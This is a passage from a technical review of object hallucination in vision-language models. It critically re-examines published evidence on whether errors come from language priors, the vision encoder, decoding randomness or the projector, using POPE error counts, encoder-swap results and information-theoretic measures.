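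The low threshold also weakens the evidence on misses. CLIP accepted 85% of the absent objects. If it could not distinguish present objects from absent ones, it would have accepted present objects at the same rate, or about 356 of the 418. It accepted 411, only about 55 more.

Jing and colleagues' results confirm that most of the errors are misses. Their LLaVA-7B had an accuracy of 87.42% and an F1 score of 86.36 on POPE random. If half of the objects are present, the model missed an object on 10.2% of all questions and gave a false alarm on 2.4%, so misses make up about 81% of the errors. The same calculation gives 85% under popular sampling and 76% under adversarial sampling. The 81% is probably too low, because false alarms should be rarer under random than under popular sampling.

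On POPE random, LLaVA-1.5 misses objects that are present far more often than it reports objects that are absent. The model described earlier showed the opposite pattern, with many more false alarms than misses. Because most of LLaVA-1.5's errors here are misses, an explanation that fits most of them may not explain any of its hallucinations.

*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) uses a similar measurement to argue the opposite. It reports that text and image are often less similar in hallucinated cases than in correct ones, and treats this as evidence that poor visual features lead to hallucination. But if the text names an object that is absent from the image, the similarity should be low. A low score could then mean that the encoder represented the absence correctly and the language model failed to use that information.

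### Answers with and without the image

Ren and colleagues argue that the language model contributes to hallucinations by comparing its answers with and without the image. In one example, the image shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 says there are seven dwarfs whether or not it receives the image.

To find out whether errors in general follow this pattern, they took the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns to possible next tokens with the image, $p_m$, and those that its language model assigns from the question alone, $p_u$. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

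$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y)\,\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the image doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the image changes them more. On POPE random, it averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones. With $p_m$ and $p_u$ exchanged, the averages were 0.28 and 0.58. Ren and colleagues concluded that language priors dominate the output when the model hallucinates.

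The figures show that the image had less influence on the wrong answers, but not why. A photograph with only weak evidence of the object would also leave the probabilities close to those without an image, even if the language model used that evidence perfectly. Since false alarms make up less than a fifth of the errors, the average of 0.46 mostly reflects misses.

Some of the errors may come from random sampling rather than a faulty component. Ren and colleagues use direct sampling as their standard setting, which means the model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes a question about a mobile phone for which LLaVA-1.5-7B gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. With direct sampling, the model would answer "Yes" about once in eleven attempts. It would always answer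 this question correctly with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable answer.

On POPE random with COCO photographs, Yin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 87.1% with greedy decoding, or 387 errors in 3,000 questions. Ren and colleagues based their test of CLIP on 512 errors, which matches the error rate they report for direct sampling. The two set-ups have very similar sampling scores on another photo collection, which suggests that they are otherwise the same. If so, the model gave the right answer the higher probability in at least 125 of the 512 cases, but sampling selected the wrong one.

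Without the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 47.57% of the questions correctly, slightly below chance. Ren and colleagues take this as further support for their explanation. The result shows that the questions can't be answered from text alone, because POPE balances present and absent objects. To connect the errors to the language prior, one would have to check, for each question, whether the model gives the same wrong answer without the image, but the paper reports only averages.

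The comparison also leaves out an important kind of prior, which depends on the other objects in the image. "Is there a lamp in the image?" does not mention a sofa or a side table, so the answer without the image can reflect only the probability the model assigns to a lamp in general. The added probability of a lamp next to this sofa arises only once the visual tokens have conveyed the furniture, so it is part of $p_m$ but not of $p_u$. A false alarm that came entirely from this prior could have a large divergence and look like an answer that relied on the image.

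In free descriptions, the text-only run also receives the words that the model has already written. Ren and colleagues measured the divergence at each position in LLaVA-1.5's answers to 60 open questions. It fell unevenly from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth. They relate this to earlier work in which hallucinations became more frequent later in an answer. But correct sentences also become more predictable as they go on, and many of the tokens don't name an object.

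### Subtracting the answer without the image

Ren and colleagues then built a correction, also called NoLan, that reduces the influence of the text-only answer while the model generates its output. It works on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $l_m$ are the logits with the image and $l_u$ those without it, the corrected logits are

$$l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)$$

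In the simpler version, NoLan-Base, $\alpha$ is 1. In NoLan-Plus it varies with $\gamma$, the average of the two KL divergences:

$$\alpha = 0.8\left(\tanh\frac{1}{\gamma} + 1\right)$$

The correction is stronger when the answers with and without the image are more alike, but the difference is small in practice. The formula gives 1.59 at the average divergence for wrong answers and 1.45 at the average for right answers.

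NoLan-Plus improved accuracy by up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.21 points for Qwen-VL-7B, an early Alibaba model. Both gains came from popular sampling on photographs from GQA, a collection of visual questions. On the COCO photographs with random sampling, which Ren and colleagues had used for their diagnosis, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 3.8 points.

If suppressing language priors reduces errors, the priors may be the cause, but a correction can also help without acting on the cause, as Yin and colleagues demonstrated with three related methods. One of them, Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), subtracts the logits for a distorted version of the image. With greedy decoding, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B on POPE random from 86.7% to 89.2%. Adding the instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, without VCD, raised accuracy to 90.2%. The model had been answering "No" too often,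 so anything that made it answer "Yes" more often could raise its score.

In experiments with direct sampling, VCD's gain also came from a rule that discards answers much less probable than the most probable one, which makes sampling close to greedy decoding. This rule alone accounted for more than half of the gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA with random sampling, and for nearly all of it with adversarial sampling.

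Yin and colleagues did not test NoLan, which has no such rule. Their greedy scores do, however, allow a comparison that the NoLan paper lacks. The published scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE random work out to these numbers of errors in 3,000 questions:

| Decoding | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 93 | 408 | 83.3% |
| NoLan-Plus with sampling | 32 | 358 | 87.0% |
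| Greedy, no correction | about 32 | about 356 | 87.1% |

NoLan-Plus removed two thirds of the false alarms and an eighth of the misses, and so did greedy decoding without any correction. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points under popular and adversarial sampling. On GQA, also with adversarial sampling, NoLan-Plus raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.2%, and greedy decoding reached 80.9%.

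The formula suggests why. When the model has no strong preference between "Yes" and "No" without the image, subtracting $l_u$ affects both answers about equally, so the formula multiplies the gap between their logits by about $1 + \alpha$. In the mobile phone example, an $\alpha$ of 1 would raise the probability of "No" from 91.2% to 99.1%, so sampling would almost always give the same answer as greedy decoding. Much of the gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B can therefore come from making its answers less random, without changing which answer the model prefers.

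Greedy decoding doesn't explain all the results. With NoLan-Plus, LLaVA-1.5-13B reaches 88.7% on POPE random, two points more than with greedy decoding. Misses fall from about 369 to 289, while false alarms rise from about 30 to 50. The correction made this model answer "Yes" more often, and the added instruction in Yin and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. Ren and colleagues also report a much larger gain for the 7B model with a differently worded question, from 61.8% to 87.5% under popular sampling, but there is no greedy score to compare it with.

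NoLan-Plus, a method for reducing object hallucinations, affects the two kinds of error differently in different models. For InstructBLIP-7B, it reduced false alarms from about 267 to 43 and increased misses from about 312 to 387. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reduced misses from 481 to 245 and raised accuracy from 83.7% to 88.6%, but it increased false alarms, which are the errors usually defined as object hallucinations, from 8 to 96.

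The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B still helps explain the misses. Less random sampling would not turn so many "No" answers into "Yes", so the subtraction itself must have mattered here. "Yes" answers rose by 236 for present objects and by only 88 for absent ones. Evidence of many of the overlooked objects had therefore reached the model's output but was too weak to change the answer. Those misses look like utilization failures, and a general reluctance to answer "Yes" would explain them at least as well as a prior about particular objects.

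Better scores on POPE may not carry over to longer answers. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about different kinds of hallucination, NoLan-Plus reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with a hallucination from 76% to 68%, or by about eight answers. NoLan-Base changed the count by one. In Yin and colleagues' experiments with greedy decoding, VCD increased the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

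Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, test the whole model and vary its inputs. In one series of questions, they keep the image the same and add text that makes the wrong answer increasingly plausible. In another, they improve the visual evidence by moving from the full scene to a close crop of the object. They find that some models are more easily misled by text and others are limited more by what they perceive, so a finding about LLaVA-1.5 may not hold for other models. An error that disappears with the crop may not come from the encoder. Cropping gives the encoder more detail of the object, but it also removes the rest of the scene, which leaves the language model with fewer irrelevant visual tokens and less context to suggest an object that isn't there.

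## Replacing or retraining the vision encoder

To test the vision encoder inside a complete model, researchers replace it or add a second one, retrain the parts that use the encoder's output, and compare the new model's errors with the old model's. If hallucinations become rarer and nothing else has changed, the old encoder was probably limiting the model.

Replacing the vision encoder always changes other parts of the model too. A projector is trained for one encoder's features, so a new encoder needs a new projector. In the LLaVA recipe, the second stage trains the language model together with the projector, so the language model's weights also end up different. A swap can at most keep the same initial language model, training data and projector training schedule. These conditions can still favour one encoder. DINOv2's projector, for instance, may need more examples than CLIP's to do equally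 well, because DINOv2 learned from images alone, while CLIP learned from captions and its features already correspond loosely to words.

Resolution and the number of visual tokens are harder to keep equal, because most encoders have a fixed input size. CLIP ViT-L/14 produces 256 patch tokens at 224 pixels and 576 at 336, so a slim vase that covers six patches at the higher resolution covers fewer than three at the lower one. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared three frozen encoders at different resolutions: CLIP at 336 pixels, DFN at 378 and SigLIP at 384. DFN and SigLIP are later models that, like CLIP, learn by matching images with text. On questions about scanned documents, SigLIP scored 31.3, CLIP 24.9 and DFN 23.1. Resolution can't fully explain these scores, since DFN had more pixels than CLIP and did worse, but the comparison doesn't show how much of SigLIP's lead came from its larger input.

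### Adding DINOv2 to CLIP

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues followed their search for CLIP-blind pairs with a series of swaps that they called Mixture of Features. They used the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5. In the additive version, they mixed the two encoders' features before the projector:

$$\alpha\,E_{\text{CLIP}}(I) + (1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{DINOv2}}(I)$$

Every mixture produces 256 visual tokens, which makes this the better controlled of their two designs. They trained the original LLaVA with seven mixtures and tested it on MMVP and on the LLaVA benchmark, which measures instruction following.

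| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

Tong and colleagues concluded that DINOv2's features improve the model's grasp of visual detail but weaken its ability to follow instructions. The weaker instruction following is clear from the table, but the improvement in visual detail is less certain because every mixture scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The original LLaVA tends to give the same answer to both images of a pair, so features that only made its answers more variable would raise the score towards 25% without improving its grasp of visual detail.

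The interleaved version gives each encoder its own projector, and the language model receives both sets of visual tokens, interleaved in their original spatial order. For the original LLaVA at 224 pixels, this raised the MMVP score from 5.5 to 16.7 without harming instruction following, which went from 81.8 to 82.8. The POPE score rose only from 50.0 to 51.0, and the model still answered "Yes" to nearly every question.

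In LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised MMVP from 24.7 to 28.0, a gain of five pairs out of 150, and POPE from 85.9 to 86.3. The baseline used images at 336 pixels and 576 visual tokens, while the model with two encoders used 224 pixels and 512 tokens, half of them from each encoder. Because the resolution was lower, DINOv2 may have contributed more than these gains show. On TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in photographs, the score fell from 61.3 to 55.3, probably in part because of the lower resolution.

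At 336 pixels, the model with two encoders reached 31.3 on MMVP and 86.7 on POPE, but it used 1,152 visual tokens, twice as many as the baseline. Tong and colleagues argue that extra tokens alone do not help, because the original LLaVA gained only half a point on MMVP when they raised its resolution and more than doubled its tokens. But that model answers "Yes" to almost everything, so it is poorly suited to detecting such a benefit. A better control would have given LLaVA-1.5 a second CLIP-type encoder in place of DINOv2.

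LLaVA-1.5 was also tested with MAE, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, instead of DINOv2. With MAE added at 224 pixels, it scored 27.3 on MMVP and 86.1 on POPE, getting one fewer MMVP pair right than with DINOv2. Unlike DINOv2, MAE had no role in selecting those pairs, so their selection cannot account for most of the gain in LLaVA-1.5.

The 336-pixel model also shows that a swap can change how well a model uses information it already has. This model received CLIP tokens at the same resolution as the baseline, plus an equal number of tokens from DINOv2. It lost nothing from CLIP's encoding, but it scored 2.6 points below the baseline on TextVQA and 2.3 points below it on the general benchmark MMBench. If additional features can make a model worse at reading text that its old features still contain, they could also improve a score without supplying missing information.

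### Comparisons of several encoders

Before LLaVA existed, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared how eight encoders affect hallucination. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, they connected each encoder to the same small text decoder and trained each combination to caption COCO photographs. Two encoders were object detectors, which describe an image as a set of regions. The other six came from CLIP. Three of these were convolutional networks, which output a grid of features, and three were transformers, which divide the image into patches. The researchers measured hallucination with CHAIR, here the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

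The largest patch-based encoder did best, with 11.6% on COCO and 33.5% on NoCaps, which includes many kinds of object that COCO lacks. The better of the two detectors was close on COCO, at 12.9%, but worse on NoCaps, at 41.1%. It was trained on COCO's object labels, which probably helped it only on COCO.

In the cleanest comparison, between two patch-based encoders of nearly the same size, reducing the patch width from 32 to 16 pixels lowered the hallucination rate from 17.9% to 14.7% on COCO and from 46.8% to 42.3% on NoCaps. However, halving the patch width also quadruples the number of patches for the same image, so the decoder had more vectors to use.

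Dai and colleagues then kept the best encoder and varied the pre-training of the combined model. Further training on matching images with captions, the kind of task CLIP was trained on, made no difference. Training the model to write the short captions of Visual Genome, each of which describes one part of an image, lowered the hallucination rate to 9.8% on COCO and 13.9% on NoCaps. The drop on NoCaps, almost 20 points, is larger than the difference between the best and worst encoders. Part of the drop occurred because the captions mentioned slightly fewer objects, and the training may also have altered the encoder's weights. Still, the model avoided most of those errors without a different kind of encoder or finer patches.

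More recent comparisons use POPE. *ML-Mamba* (2024), which uses a non-transformer language model, reports 86.6 for DINOv2, 87.4 for SigLIP and 88.3 for the two together. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), the largest DINOv2 model reached 88.6% on POPE with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but averaged only 30.0 on tests that involve reading text and charts. An encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2, can evidently provide most of the information needed to answer POPE's questions.

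*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most informative comparison because it pairs many encoders with each of two language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The encoders include CLIP ViT-L/14 and several sizes of SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP. The table shows its results alongside those of the two papers that added DINOv2, all as changes in points.

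| Swap | Also different | POPE | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP to CLIP + DINOv2, LLaVA-1.5 (*Eyes Wide Shut?*) | 336 to 224 pixels | +0.4 | MMVP +3.3, TextVQA −6.0 |
| The same swap | 576 to 1,152 tokens | +0.8 | MMVP +6.6, TextVQA −2.6 |
| SigLIP to SigLIP + DINOv2 (*ML-Mamba*) | second encoder | +0.9 | TextVQA +1.4 |
| CLIP to SigLIP2, Qwen2.5 | larger encoder | +0.2 | TextVQA +5.0 |
| CLIP to SigLIP2, Qwen2.5 | larger encoder, 224 to 384 pixels | +0.8 | TextVQA +14.1 |
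| CLIP to SigLIP2, Qwen3 | larger encoder, 224 to 384 pixels | +6.4 | TextVQA +14.5 |

In five of the six rows, POPE changes by less than a point while at least one test of fine detail changes by more. The fourth row is the best matched, since both encoders take 224-pixel images and use the same patch width. In that row, SigLIP2 read text considerably better but did not detect objects any better.

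The last two rows show the same encoder swap with different language models. The gain in reading text is almost identical, as expected if it comes from the encoder. But the gain on POPE is eight times as large with Qwen3 as with Qwen2.5. Testing only Qwen3 would therefore suggest that CLIP causes many of the errors on POPE, while testing only Qwen2.5 would suggest that it doesn't.

Changing the language model while keeping the encoder has equally uneven effects. With CLIP, going from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lowered the POPE score from 89.2 to 85.2. With the largest SigLIP2 model, the same change raised the score from 84.7 to 91.8. TextVQA scores changed by less than 1.5 points in both cases. A higher resolution could also lower the POPE score. With Qwen2.5, one size of SigLIP2 scored 90.0 at 384 pixels and 84.9 at 512, although it read text slightly better at 512.

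A model that reads small print better is unlikely to have become worse at recognizing common objects such as chairs and dogs. These models more likely differ in how readily they answer "Yes", which can change from one training run to the next and affects POPE scores but not TextVQA scores. Until someone reports repeated training runs, which would show how much of the variation is chance, a half-point difference on POPE is weak evidence that one encoder is better than another.

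### Shallower layers of the same encoder

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided most of these confounds by using a single encoder. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, and LLaVA takes its patch tokens from layer 23. They trained 24 LLaVA-style models, each using patch tokens from a different CLIP layer, with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and LLaVA-1.5's training data. The resolution, the number of visual tokens and the length of each vector were the same in all 24.

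| CLIP layer | POPE | TextVQA | CVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 8.0 | 40.1 |
| 12 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 41.8 |
| 18 | 84.3 | 31.4 | 47.3 |
| 19 | 81.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| 20 | 84.8 | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| 23 | 84.0 | 33.7 | 44.3 |
| 24 | 83.7 | 30.6 | 46.7 |

Layer 18 beats layer 23 on CVBench, which tests counting, spatial relations and depth. On POPE, about half of the layers from 13 to 20 score slightly higher than layer 23. Chen and colleagues take these results as a sign that the usual choice of layer is not always the best. Scores dip at layer 19 on all three tests, which is a reason to give little weight to small differences between neighbouring layers.

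The large difference between the first layers and the last ones is more instructive. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so the features at layer 23 are a function of the features at layer 1:

$$h^{(23)} = g\big(h^{(1)}\big)$$

Layer 1 holds at least as much information about the image as layer 23, because layer 23 is computed from layer 1. (Strictly, this applies only to a layer's full set of vectors, including the class token, which LLaVA discards.) Yet the model that reads layer 1 scores 14 points lower on POPE. Missing information can't explain any of that difference. The later layers rearrange what the first one holds into a form that a small projector and a language model can use.

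A better score with a new encoder may mean that the old one had lost the evidence, but this result shows that a difference of 14 points can also arise when the old encoder had kept it. Ordinary training also does not reliably make up for features that are hard to read. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the second-stage data from 665,000 to a million examples, the POPE score for layer 3 rose only from 72.3 to 74.1.

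The same experiment gave a different result for layers 18 and 23. On CVBench, layer 18 beat layer 23 by 3.0 points with 665,000 training examples, by 0.8 with 737,000 and by 0.6 with a million. The encoder was frozen, so layer 23's features cannot have gained any detail. Chen and colleagues infer that the deep layers hold the detail in a less accessible form and that the projector needs more data to extract it. Many of the added examples were about counting and position, which CVBench tests, so adding other kinds of data might not have narrowed the gap.

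They also report that larger language models, of 2.7 and 7 billion parameters, did not score much higher on POPE, and they conclude that the quality of the visual features is the main limit on hallucination. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this, because the POPE score also changed when only the amount of training data did. With layer 23 and the same language model, it rose from 84.0 to 86.2 when the data grew to 737,000 examples, and fell back to 84.0 with a million. That two-point change is about five times what interleaving DINOv2 at 224 pixels added in LLaVA-1.5.

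Adding features from CLIP's layers 17 and 18 to those from layer 23 raised the POPE score by 1.5 points and the TextVQA score by 4.6, without a second encoder or more visual tokens. The middle layers may have contributed detail that layer 23 lacks, or the same detail in a form that was easier to use. Either way, CLIP alone provided some of the benefit that researchers have sought from other encoders.

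### Retraining CLIP on altered captions

Another option is to try to correct CLIP rather than replace it. Jing and colleagues draw on earlier work about hallucination in CLIP itself and trace the problem to CLIP's training data. Web captions are short, and the wrong captions that CLIP has to reject usually describe an entirely different scene. CLIP can therefore tell a living room from a beach without encoding whether there is a lamp.

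Their remedy was to train CLIP further on captions that are almost right. They had GPT-4 add one to three absent objects to a correct caption, chosen in the same three ways as the absent objects in POPE, or remove one or two objects that are present. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{itc} + \lambda_1\max\big(0,\ \tau_1 - I\cdot T^{+} + I\cdot T^{*}\big) + \lambda_2\max\big(0,\ \tau_2 - I\cdot T^{neg} + I\cdot T^{-}\big)$$

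where $I$ is the image vector and $T^{+}$ the vector of the correct caption. The first term is CLIP's usual loss with the altered captions added to the wrong answers. The second requires the correct caption to match the image better than any wrong caption $T^{*}$, by a margin $\tau_1$. The third requires an altered caption, $T^{neg}$, to match better than an unrelated one, $T^{-}$, because most of it is still true. The two kinds of alteration work against different errors. Rejecting captions with an invented object should reduce false alarms, while rejecting captions that omit an object should reduce misses.

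Jing and colleagues put the retrained CLIP into LLaVA-1.5-7B and repeated both stages of training. They also tried leaving CLIP unchanged and adding training examples in which the model had to describe what was inside marked boxes in the image. The table gives accuracy in percent. POPE-NoCaps uses POPE's questions with photographs from NoCaps.

| Model | POPE adversarial | POPE-NoCaps adversarial | Attributes | Relations |
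|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.13 | 74.77 | 64.67 | 67.57 |
| With retrained CLIP | 85.87 | 75.77 | 67.67 | 67.00 |
| With boxes, original CLIP | 85.53 | 76.50 | 69.01 | 69.75 |

The retrained encoder helped a little. On adversarial POPE, the published scores imply about 9 fewer false alarms and 13 fewer misses per 3,000 questions. If missing information in CLIP had caused most of the errors, and the retraining had restored it, the improvement should have been much larger. But the retraining may not have restored it, because it acts on the class token, through the image vector, while LLaVA receives the patch tokens.

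The alternative model, which was trained on boxes and kept the original CLIP, did better than the one with the retrained CLIP on POPE-NoCaps, attributes and relations, and trailed it by at most half a point on POPE. Its lead on attributes and relations is partly due to the new training captions, which described the same kinds of detail. But captions cannot supply visual information missing from the encoder's features, so at least some of the evidence must have been in the original features, and the model learned to use it.

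### Correcting the encoder's output

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the encoder's features while the model runs. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) claims to be the first paper to trace hallucinations to the vision encoder, although Tong and colleagues had argued for that source in January 2024. *SHIELD* describes three faults in CLIP: it gives some patch tokens excessive weight, it produces features of common objects regardless of what the image shows, and its output changes too easily when the image is slightly disturbed.

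As evidence for the second fault, they asked LLaVA-1.5 about images of random noise, and it often reported cars, chairs and tables. We would expect the same from a language model whose prior favours common objects and which receives nothing useful from the image, so the test can't separate the two explanations. For the first fault, they show that hallucinations are more frequent when the longest patch token is much longer than average. This is a correlation, and cluttered or unusual photographs might produce both.

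SHIELD has one correction for each fault. The first lets the model write a caption, compares every patch token with the words of that caption, and enlarges the tokens that match. The second subtracts the encoder's average output for 32 images of noise:

$$x' = x + x\odot W, \qquad x'' = x' - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}E(n_i)$$

Here $x$ stands for the patch tokens, $W$ for weights between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ for a noise image. The third correction changes the decoding rather than the features. It perturbs the image so that CLIP no longer matches it with the caption, then subtracts the logits produced from the perturbed image, much as Visual Contrastive Decoding does.

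Huang and colleagues added the corrections one at a time. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's detailed descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.8% to 46.4% with the decoding changes, to 40.4% after enlarging the matching tokens, and to 36.6% after subtracting the noise features. Most of the improvement came from the two changes to the features. On AMBER, another benchmark, the model hallucinated less and mentioned more of the objects that were present.

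The size of these gains suggests that the encoder's original features already held the evidence for many of the right answers and that the language model used it poorly. Both steps change the emphasis of the encoder's output. The subtraction removes the same fixed vectors for every image, so it preserves the differences between images and cannot add evidence. Enlarging a token changes its length but not its direction, and the model uses the uncorrected features to write the caption that guides the enlargement.

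On POPE the same method has a different effect. Accuracy on random questions rose from 83.2% to 91.3%. Part of this comes from less random sampling, since greedy decoding alone gives about 87%, but four points remain. If half of the objects are present, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply the following numbers of errors in 3,000 questions:

| LLaVA-1.5 on POPE | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
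| Random, without SHIELD | about 100 | about 405 |
| Random, with SHIELD | about 95 | about 165 |
| Adversarial, without SHIELD | about 225 | about 410 |
| Adversarial, with SHIELD | about 365 | about 160 |

Almost all of the gain comes from objects that the model had previously missed. On adversarial questions, SHIELD increased object hallucinations, which it was designed to suppress, by more than half, and accuracy rose only because misses fell even more. Huang and colleagues cite the adversarial result as a sign that encoder faults are a major cause of hallucination. Their method seems to bring out evidence of objects that are present, but it also makes the model more likely to report absent objects that fit the scene.

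Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, look for individual tokens that the encoder represents unreliably. They find that hallucinations are more common when more of the visual tokens have high epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's limited knowledge and not from noise in the data. They mask such tokens inside the encoder. Masking can only remove information, so if it prevents a hallucination, the encoder had supplied something misleading. This is a different encoder fault from losing the evidence.

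A repair that works at one stage doesn't prove that the fault lies there, either. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding* also masks uncertain visual tokens, but it does this while the language model generates its answer, and it measures the tokens' uncertainty by projecting them into text space. A researcher could present the first method as evidence that the encoder is at fault and this one as evidence that the decoding is.

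Uncertainty in the visual features also helps to detect hallucinations. *FaithSCAN* (2026) finds that this signal is weak on its own but adds a good deal to signals from the generated text on POPE. It infers that object hallucinations are closely tied to failures of perception. *Revisit What You See* (2025) gives evidence against this. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to the names of real and hallucinated objects while writing a caption, with and without the visual tokens. Even in captions that contained a hallucination, the visual tokens shifted probability towards the objects that were actually present. This suggests that the encoder had not failed on those images as a whole, though it may still have encoded the one misleading region badly.

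## Measuring what the projector and token compression lose

The projector receives nothing but the encoder's output, which limits what it can do. Let $O$ stand for whether the photograph contains a lamp. With $E_I$ for the patch tokens and $E_A$ for the visual tokens, as before,

$$\mathrm{MI}(O;E_A) \le \mathrm{MI}(O;E_I)$$

where MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This rule is the data-processing inequality. No amount of training lets a projector add evidence of a lamp that the patch tokens lack. It can lose evidence, by turning different patch tokens into the same visual tokens.

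Mutual information includes evidence that no practical network could find, so the inequality doesn't determine how well a language model will do. A projector can keep all the evidence and still make it easier or harder for the language model to use, much as CLIP's later layers rearrange what its first layer contains.

### Probes before and after the projector

Jing and colleagues, whose tests of single components led them to blame the encoder and the projector, also examined whether LLaVA's projector loses visual information. They defined the loss in terms of V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of readouts $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

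$$I_{\mathcal V}(\Phi\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\Phi),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\Phi)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f(\Phi)(Y)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is a representation and $Y$ is the label to predict. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\Phi)$ is the lowest average loss that any readout in the family can achieve with $\Phi$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss without it.

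If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, and processing can only reduce it. With a narrower family, processing can also increase it. Suppose a label depends on whether a number is far from zero in either direction. A linear classifier fails on the number itself but succeeds on its square, even though squaring discards the sign.

Jing and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the features before the projector and another on the features after it, for three standard image-classification datasets. The results, in percent, are for LLaVA-13B according to the paper's table, although its text names the 7B version.

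| Dataset | Classes | Before the projector | After the projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.27 | 96.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 81.78 | 81.02 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 71.97 | 70.83 |

Jing and colleagues concluded that the projector preserves visual features well. The drops in accuracy are indeed small, and the 0.12-point drop on CIFAR-10 amounts to 12 of 10,000 test images. But they also state that equal accuracy would mean the visual tokens retain all the information, which is too strong, because a projector could delete everything unrelated to the labels without lowering the score. A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that information was lost, since the information may only have become harder for a linear classifier to extract.

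Whole-image classification is also a poor test for small objects. The labelled object in an ImageNet photograph is usually large, so hundreds of tokens carry evidence of it and the classifier doesn't need many of them. If the classifier averages all 576 tokens, an object on six of them contributes about 1% of that average. CIFAR photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so when they are enlarged to 336 by 336, each patch covers little more than one original pixel in each direction and there is no fine detail for the projector to lose. A more relevant probe would try to detect objects that cover only a few patches, before and after projection.

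### Neighbours and patches in *Lost in Embeddings*

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied the projectors of LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Idefics2, an open model from Hugging Face. The projectors' input and output sizes differ considerably.

| Model | Patch tokens | Visual tokens | Total numbers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 590,000 and 2,359,000 |
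| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 737,000 and 516,000 |
| Idefics2-8B | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 664,000 and 262,000 |

Their first method compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after projection. They averaged the tokens of each image into one vector and found the $k$ images with the closest vectors. The overlap ratio is the share of those neighbours that remain the same:

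$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

On three image collections, the ratio was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a maximum of 61.6% for LLaVA at $k=100$. For Qwen2.5-VL it was about 10%. By comparison, two unrelated lists of 100 neighbours from 10,000 images would overlap by about 1%.

A projector can change which images are nearest neighbours without losing information. For example, if three images have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. If a projector triples the first coordinate, the second vector becomes (3, 0), and the third image is now nearest to the first. Dividing that coordinate by three would undo the change exactly. The ratio also depends on how the researcher compares images. For LLaVA's ten nearest neighbours, it was 55% with averaged tokens and 38% with all the tokens, normalized.

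Li, Tang and colleagues checked whether the changed neighbourhoods were worse by searching a collection of bird photographs for others of the same species. The share of searches with a correct match among the top five fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. (The paper's text gives a relative drop of 41.4% for LLaVA, but that matches its results for the single best match under another similarity measure.)

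For Qwen2.5-VL, the share rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. Its projector cannot have added information about the species, so it must have made the information easier to find by distance. Much of this gain disappeared when the researchers ranked images by inner product instead, with the patch tokens alone reaching 24.2% and the visual tokens 26.7%.

Li, Tang and colleagues' second method tests for loss more directly. They trained a network to reconstruct the original patch tokens from the visual tokens and measured the squared error for each patch. Any information the network recovers must still be in the visual tokens. They acknowledge that information it fails to recover may not be lost, since the network may not have learned to recover it.

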